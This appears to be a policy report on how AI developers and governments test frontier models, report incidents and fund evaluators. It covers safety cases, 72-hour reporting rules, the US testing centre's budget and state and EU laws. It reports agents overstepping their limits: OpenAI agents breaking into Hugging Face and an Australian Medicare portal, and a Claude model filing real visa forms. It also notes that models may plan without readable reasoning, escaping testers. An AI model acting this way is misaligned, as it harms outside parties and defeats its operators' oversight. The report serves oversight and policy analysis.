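The fourth claim supports the second and third. If a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning, testers may have missed its attempts, so a clean record is much weaker evidence. This is a real concern because GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly long problems without writing out its reasoning.

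The argument is also less certain than the individual claims it rests on. If Apollo were 95% confident in each of the four claims, it could be as little as 80% confident that all four were true, because the four 5% chances of error could add up to 20%.

When a developer releases a new version, reviewers can reuse the parts of the argument that still apply. A new filter might change only the evidence about detection, while new training could undermine all four claims. This could save a lot of work, provided the developer reports every change that matters.

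Reviewers have already examined something close to a safety case. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because Anthropic had set out its reasoning, METR could accept the overall conclusion and still identify a step it doubted.

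However, the developer normally writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. It can choose favourable evidence or leave out a claim it cannot support, so reviewers need enough access to look for what is missing. Even an honest developer might leave out a danger it had not foreseen. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests, written before July 2026, might have covered one agent escaping from its test network but not a large group of agents working together, as they did against Hugging Face.

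## What continuous coordination between labs and government requires

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health site while looking up medical spending. A Claude model also sent visa applications to the US State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The repeat in August suggests that nobody had noticed the problem in May.

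A review just before release comes too late to prevent incidents like these. It also goes out of date, because developers later retrain the model, connect it to new tools and change its safeguards, while attackers look for new jailbreaks. Developers and government testers therefore need to stay in contact from the start of training until the model is retired.

### Seven contacts over a model's life

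No federal law requires the full sequence below. The deadlines are suggestions, and the last column gives the authority behind each contact so far.

| Contact | Who tells whom | Possible deadline | Authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected capabilities | Developer tells CAISSI and the NSA | At the start of a large training run, and again if a snapshot does better than expected | Voluntary; the June order lets developers ask whether a model is covered |
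| Test plan | Developer and CAISSI agree in writing | Two weeks before testers get the model | CAISSI's agreements with five developers |
| Findings | Testers tell the developer's security staff | Serious flaws within a day, the rest by the end of the review | Officials choose what to share |
| Fixes | Developer sends the corrected version to the testers who found the fault | Before release | Voluntary |
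| Major changes | Developer tells CAISSI | Two weeks before customers get the changed model | Voluntary |
| Incidents | Developer tells the affected party and one federal office | Within 72 hours | Voluntary federal practices and a White House demand |
| Retest | CAISSI repeats the relevant tests | Before the developer restarts the model or extends its use | CAISSI's agreements allow tests after release |

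Early notice of a model's expected capabilities gives testers time to build a hard enough test, which can take months, as Zero Energy did. Developers guard their forecasts closely, but they could, for example, disclose only that the next model will probably pass all the government's current hacking tasks by March.

The test plan should settle the model version, the test settings and what happens if testers get less time than agreed, as happened to SecureBio with Astra. Extending the testing period could delay a launch, so the developer has to send someone with authority over the launch date to agree the plan.

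Some findings concern other people's software. During OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra found two previously unreported flaws that the software's makers needed to know about. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which might be a suitable place to send such findings.

The testers who found a fault should also confirm the fix, because they know how they triggered the fault. UK AISI did not get to confirm a fix properly on the final version of GPT-5.5. After an incident, a developer can replay what the agent did and check that the new controls would have stopped it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists this kind of replay among the voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October. The agencies also warn developers that careless retraining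 after an incident could reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect.

Under these practices, the company's senior leaders decide when to restart. A government tester who thinks they are restarting too soon can object but cannot stop them. To stop them, another agency would have to use a separate legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### What counts as an incident

The same October document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

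A control incident is caused by the AI system itself, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident involves somebody attacking a computer system. The AI system need not hack anything. An agent making unauthorised payments or contacting outsiders without permission could count as a control incident, and so could the case of the model that filed the visa forms.

The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent as having been instructed. This exclusion is useful for studying why models misbehave on their own, but the victim suffers the same damage either way. A reporting rule for control incidents would therefore need a companion rule for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

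It would also need a severity scale. FAR.AI found that a single model can have hundreds of universal jailbreaks, and an office that received an urgent report about each would soon stop reading them. The agencies advise companies to score the severity of their incidents, but leave a common scoring system for future work. Until one exists, developers could immediately report anything that reached an outsider's systems and send near-misses in a monthly batch.

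In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants recommended common formats for incident reports. They also discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident, because the same model may act differently under the same conditions. Developers therefore have to save the logs and the exact model version from the time of the incident.

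### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the model reached public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records. Services Australia says the model also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking.

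OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, when the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to review earlier training and test runs. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), staff read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office had heard only the weekend before, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

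If OpenAI made its discovery on 15 August, the delay before the email breaks down like this:

58 days undetected + 26 days before OpenAI gave notice = 84 days

A deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 26 days. A rule about checking logs could have shortened the 58:

| Rule | Notice to Australia | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
| Notice within 72 hours of discovery | About 18 August | 61 |
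| Log review within a week of each test, then notice within 72 hours | 28 June | 10 |

The last row assumes a reviewer would have recognised the break-in. That is plausible, because the agent was blocked repeatedly before it got through, and monitoring software can flag that pattern before anyone reads the logs.

The 72-hour limit comes from a planned US rule for critical infrastructure. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, probably from early 2027. Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have helped Australia, because it puts the duty to report on the company that suffers an incident, and Services Australia is a foreign agency that did not know it had suffered one. A rule for AI incidents therefore has to put the duty on the developer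 whose model caused them.

The planned rule usefully starts the clock when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The company then has 72 hours to report it and can add details later. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under such a rule, it could not have waited for the investigation to end.

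On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. OpenAI has a reason to delay telling the public, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but this does not justify a delay in telling the system's owner privately. The model had found a way to make the agency's server run instructions without an account or password, and presumably somebody else could have done the same while OpenAI was investigating.

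Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays on the Australian government's side as well. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

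A better-chosen recipient would have helped. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would point to a different failure inside OpenAI. Each government could publish one address for reporting AI incidents and keep someone on duty who can check that a report is genuine. Each developer could name an executive whom staff must tell about any break-in at a government agency on the day they find it.

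An American reporting system might not alert a foreign victim. The October practices separately ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not its final target. A developer following that advice would have notified Services Australia without waiting for the US government to pass on the information.

### Clearances and trade secrets

The NSA's benchmark is classified, so officials can discuss its details only with people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. US agencies normally give clearances only to citizens, but AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. A manager with a clearance could learn that a model can break into a certain kind of system and still be forbidden to tell the engineer who has to fix the problem.

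Officials could write an unclassified version of each finding that describes the behaviour to correct and leaves out the target and the method. Intelligence agencies already do this when they warn companies about cyberattacks. Some fixes will require the classified details. Background checks can take months, so a developer should get a few engineers cleared well before a review.

The October practices call for developers to share timelines and transcripts with incident responders, but a transcript can reveal developers' own secrets, such as how an unreleased model reasons or is trained. Services Australia mainly needed the times, commands and addresses the agent used. OpenAI could have handed those over immediately and let a cleared government tester read the rest to check that OpenAI had left out nothing important.

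National Law Review notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court, and suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but its engineers may then have to wait for permission before they tell a victim what happened.

### Sharing information between laboratories

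When one developer has an incident, the others can check their own logs for the same behavior. For example, another company might discover that its agents are leaving notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, before those agents attack anybody. The October practices encourage developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers to share lessons from such incidents.

Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce it, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A jailbreak technique or the record of a break-in fits that description fairly well, but prices, customer lists and launch dates do not. An agreement between developers to hold back their models until all of them pass the same test might make everybody safer, but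 it would be legally riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing to delay their products.

Developers can reduce the legal risk by sending technical reports through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, under written rules about what to leave out. They would still benefit from official guidance on agreements to wait.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may also let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Similar supervision would help keep the largest AI companies from writing the rules to suit themselves.

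### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

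After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it is to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

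They put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Until it exists, developers are told to disclose immediately but have no settled procedure for doing so. Michael could start with the definition of a control incident that the three agencies published the day after the meeting. He would still have to define "immediately" in hours and specify what happens to a company that reports late.

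A threatening tone could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a developer that seldom checks its logs will have less to report. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the Force responded with a warning to the whole industry. American aviation regulators handle this problem by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar promise for AI developers could exclude deliberate misconduct and repeated failures to fix the same fault.

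### When agencies disagree

A developer whose agent breaks into an American company could now have to deal with several federal offices. Under the October practices, it should make any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily share further details with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Michael's system may add another recipient, and CAISSI also has an informal channel to the White House.

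The critical infrastructure rule reduces duplicate reporting by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it has already reported to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The government could similarly have one office take each AI incident report and forward it to the other offices within a day.

Forwarding reports does not settle disagreements about what to do. CAISSI might think an agent is safe to restart while the NSA does not. According to Anthropic, senior officials and CAISI's researchers already disagreed over Fable 5's safeguards. If a lead office had the authority to decide and a duty to record the other agencies' objections, the developer would at least know whose decision to follow. The Force could name that office before its 120 days end.

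The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to keep its prosecutors' investigations from conflicting and to act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. At the task force's request, prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an AI case and before they seek charges. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) finds no separate approval requirement but predicts that notification will slow investigations somewhat. Because the task force links prosecutors to the Force, a frank incident report could become evidence against the company that wrote it. This is a further reason to settle in advance how the government may use these reports.

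### The White House accord

Each of the six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September promised four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

- Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
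- An external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems.

The first layer fits the incidents of 2026 well because it covers training and specifically includes stopping models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways. With good controls of this kind in June, OpenAI might have caught the Medicare break-in the same day.

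However, none of the four layers includes reporting to the government or to a victim. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so an incident could pass through all four without anyone outside learning of it. The accord also appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may narrow the difference. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

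On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories and set dates. By then, government and industry had a few arrangements in use and many more on order:

| Arrangement | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing agreements | In use since 2024 |
| OpenAI's public reports of model misbehaviour | Six published on 16 September |
| Federal incident practices | Published on 16 October; voluntary |
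| Federal incident reporting system | Assigned to Michael on 15 October |
| Science advisers' report on AI risk | Force agreed on 15 October to commission it |
| Internal teams and external auditors | Promised by 31 December |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Promised by 31 January 2027 |
| Board committees' review of compliance | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

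The last row refers to a committee at each company, so the accord does not create a single oversight board for the industry. The White House announced the dates, and CNA reports no penalty for missing them.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the auditors may start without knowing what they are checking against. The board committees could meet on the day the standards take effect, when there would be hardly any record of compliance to review. Their first meetings can still be useful if the directors decide which incidents the auditor must report to them and how soon, and who will tell the government and anyone harmed by the company's models.

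## The money, staff and independence of government evaluators

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* what role this leaves for government testing. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and developers do not pay them. The US testing centre, called CAISI until this autumn and CAISSI since, has both advantages, but it has a small budget and no permanent director, and officials have restricted what it publishes.

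### The centre's budget

AP puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, while Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Both figures include the $10 million that Congress provided for fiscal year 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, because the centre could spread the loan over two years:

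$10 million + ($10 million / 2) = $15 million

The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on 30 September. AP published its report in November, so its lower figure may also be more current.

The loan also explains most of the disagreement about the British budget. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, and AP reports about eight times. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

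The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. This includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and tracking AI progress. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would pay for managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

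Developers waiting for a review would care mostly about the two testing items, which total $38.3 million. That figure may be too low, because IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, and a model beat UK AISI's Zero Energy much sooner than that.

Others have suggested similar sums. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with secure computing facilities. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in July that the centre would need nearly $100 million a year.

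| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | The limit in Obernolte's bill |
| $26 million | IFP's minimum for a useful centre |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| $67–155 million | Federation of American Scientists' enlarged centre, which would cost another $155–275 million to set up |
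| $84 million | IFP's estimate for the whole Action Plan |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate |

IFP adds that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. This comparison is a weak argument for a bigger budget, because a larger government does not make a model more expensive to test.

### How UK AISI compares

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer. It also has almost six times the funding, so it can spend nearly twice as much per employee, including on computing and outside specialists.

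Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can legally force a developer to hand over a model. CAISI should have better access, because the leading developers are American and it can test their models in classified settings. UK AISI depends on the same companies, and until this autumn the Trump administration blocked it from receiving American models. Yet Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. These cards are the best public evidence of what each body contributed, but they probably understate CAISI's work, because developers decide what goes into them and may have had to leave out classified findings.

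Lack of skill is unlikely to be the explanation. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as widely considered among the strongest in Washington. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It also helped with hacking tasks that its safeguards should have stopped.

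UK AISI has more influence over its own government. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its leadership has not been very settled either, and in September 2025 it got an interim director. But he had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, which ministers already relied on, and the institute kept publishing its results.

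### Changes of leadership

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials removed him once they realised where he had worked.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over later that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official described his appointment as temporary from the outset, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, became acting head while assessing candidates for the permanent post. The post was still vacant in November.

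The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it from around April. The Information reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Cairncross and Kratsios (summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The informal reporting to a White House office that AP described in November may be part of the same arrangement.

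### When the public reports stopped

The White House halted the reports in June. Officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June, according to a Wall Street Journal article from the week after the signing, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had written to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

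The August date comes from AP, which says Congress started asking about the missing reports that month. Budd had already asked in June, so AP may be referring to a letter of 13 August from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. Khanna (2026) complained more narrowly that CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had covered censorship in earlier Chinese models.

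CAISI continued to publish some assessments. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and the full report includes figures from 17 July. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to American models. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment mentions the leading American models only as unnamed competitors.

Developers can still get their own results privately if officials choose to share them. But they can no longer learn from what CAISI found in a competitor's model, or check that CAISI tested that model as thoroughly as their own.

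### What these weaknesses mean for a review

It is not publicly known whether developers already have to wait for CAISSI's testers. A small team can develop a long queue well before it is busy all the time. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after its release. Suppose a team assesses one model at a time, each assessment takes exactly three weeks, and models arrive at random. The average wait before testing begins is:

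W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

S is the length of an assessment, and ρ is the share of the year in which the team is busy. With 12 models a year, the team is busy 69% of the time and a model waits 3.4 weeks on average. With 16 models, the team is busy 92% of the time and the average wait is 18 weeks. If a second team took half of the 16 models, the average wait would fall to about nine days.

Real waits could be longer, because developers often launch models close together. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. But officials have a model for only 30 days under the June order, so an overloaded centre would probably shorten its tests rather than make a developer wait for months. The developer might then keep its launch date but get a less useful review.

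Losing experienced staff also makes reviews worse. IFP notes that testers read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it failed because a question was faulty. A new hire may take months to learn this. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 of them, even if none of it went to computing. At a centre of that size, losing three senior people would remove more than a tenth of the technical staff.

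Developers find it harder to plan when responsibility shifts within government. When Lutnick reorganised the centre in 2025, the Commerce Department promised that it would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A year later, the NSA had the final say on which models to cover, and senior officials elsewhere were negotiating releases. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, without naming CAISI as a participant, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A developer that agreed a test plan with CAISI's staff could not be sure that the officials making the decisions would accept the results.

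Government officials may ignore CAISI's findings, as they reportedly did with Fable 5. A developer can spend weeks helping the testers, get a good result and still be asked to delay its model. Having their findings ignored also gives CAISI's staff less reason to stay, since most of them could earn more at an AI company.

### The case for moving closer to the White House

AP reported that some people think working more closely with Trump's staff could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. This argument is reasonable, because in June CAISI had the technical knowledge but was far removed from the people making the decisions. If its testers had joined the officials' discussions of Amazon's jailbreak, they could have explained how serious it was before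 anybody set a deadline.

Leung's two jobs in Britain suggest that an evaluator can be close to political leaders and still work independently. However, UK AISI publishes many of its findings, which makes it harder for politicians to misrepresent them. AP reports that critics worry the White House could change or suppress the American centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a danger to pressure a company they dislike. There is no public evidence that officials have altered a finding, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell if they had.

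Moving the officials would do less harm if the centre saved a dated copy of each assessment before sending it to the White House. Congress's intelligence committees could read the classified parts. Officials could still reject the testers' advice, but they could not later claim the testers had agreed.

### More money and competitive pay

Congress can increase the centre's budget directly, or the Commerce Department can move money to it from elsewhere in NIST. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which IFP considers roughly 70% flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take just under a tenth of that flexible money. NIST's other laboratories would lose funding, but some of their AI work overlaps with the centre's.

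IFP also recommends creating a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and charities could support the agency's work. The foundation might help with training programmes, but money from AI companies would give them influence over the people who test their models. If Congress creates the foundation, it should keep developers' money out of CAISSI's evaluations.

More money would help most if the centre could spend it on pay. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, but says senior researchers would need more. Special federal pay rules for scientists allow higher salaries. Kratsios told the House hearing that the centre needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", working for the government for a while before returning to industry. The centre could also borrow staff from other agencies, although IFP considers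 this a stopgap.

Short stints in government create conflicts of interest, because a tester may expect to work next for a company whose model she is testing. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was CAISI's head of AI safety in the summer and has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

CAISI could allow staff to move between AI companies and government, but require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies and not test their former employer's models for a year or two. It could also make staff wait before joining a company whose model they had tested. Because CAISI tests models from most of the major developers, a long wait would put off people who want to return to industry. Six months might be a sensible compromise.

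It is hard to keep a director away from a former employer's models, so the White House had good reason to ask whether Burns had a conflict of interest. But his removal seems to have resulted from Anthropic's dispute with the administration. If a former Google or OpenAI employee could have kept the job, the administration was not applying a conflict-of-interest rule, and the removal gave other Anthropic researchers reason to think the government might not want them.

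### A legal footing and a new home

Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre and its duties into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorize up to $20 million a year, double the current appropriation but less than the $27 million the president has requested. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

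Obernolte proposed raising the limit to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying it was too early to know what the centre would need. Transformer's sources said the figure was low because House rules prevent a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. The science committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million limit.

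Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, under the bill, the centre could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of its current work. Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, and might reassure people deciding whether to work there. It would not by itself stop the White House from dismissing another director or halting more reports. To guard against that, Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a summary of each assessment unless officials gave a written security reason for withholding it.

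The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a company that its model is unsafe. The Energy Department has experience in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

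Moving the centre would take time, and developers would have to get used to yet another set of contacts. The centre's influence would also depend on whether the president listened to its new parent department.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests leaving CAISI where it is and having the Commerce Department sponsor a separate research laboratory. An outside organisation would run the laboratory with federal money. Such laboratories can usually pay more than the civil service. Developers could keep the same contacts at CAISI while the laboratory built harder tests, though the government would have to pay for both.

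## Whether legislation would make evaluation more predictable

A larger budget for the US testing centre would not make it clearer what a review requires of developers. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers, and members of Congress have drafted two national versions. These laws are much clearer than the voluntary federal review about which companies they cover and who enforces them. They are less clear about how safe a model has to be.

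### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

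The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can read all of this before it starts training, but the Act does not specify how good its tests must be. It asks for methods that reflect the "state of the art", which in this field can change within months. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Its safety and security chapter names four dangers that developers must always assess:

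- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, use outside evaluators. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

However, each signatory defines its own risk levels and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission can disagree. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

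The Commission does not clear models before release, so a developer can choose its own launch date. The uncertainty comes after release, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation, and an order to withdraw a model could come when customers depend on it, as happened with Fable 5. But the Commission would have to give its reasons, and the developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to overturn the decision. Anthropic had no comparable procedure for challenging Lutnick's order.

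### Safety plans, audits and permission in the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

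Suppose a developer's safety plan says it will spend ten days testing each new model's hacking ability. A law that requires the developer to publish the plan lets outsiders see this commitment, and an audit checks whether the developer kept it. A permission rule, which none of the three states has, would have an official decide whether the test results were good enough for release.

The state laws are therefore predictable partly because they require less. A developer can publish its report on launch day, and an annual audit does not delay any particular model. But if an audit checks only whether a developer followed its plan, a developer with a bad plan can pass. For example, a developer whose plan calls for ten days of testing would pass by testing for ten days, even if that is too short to find a dangerous ability.

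### Overlapping rules and state experiments

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues that businesses need one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states might define AI products differently and that small companies might leave states where compliance is too hard. Schruers cited as an example laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can keep to do so.

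That conflict is real, but it concerns online safety, and the frontier laws conflict much less. A developer that reports every serious incident to both California and New York within 72 hours meets both deadlines. It still has to fill in two forms and check two definitions, but the companies with the heaviest duties can afford the extra work.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, but these figures cover AI of every kind. It also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence of what a few safety reports cost OpenAI or Google.

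Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and Illinois's audits could be a useful experiment. After a year or two, other lawmakers could see what the auditors found, how much they charged and whether enough qualified auditors existed. Congress would not have this evidence if it required audits everywhere at once.

Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

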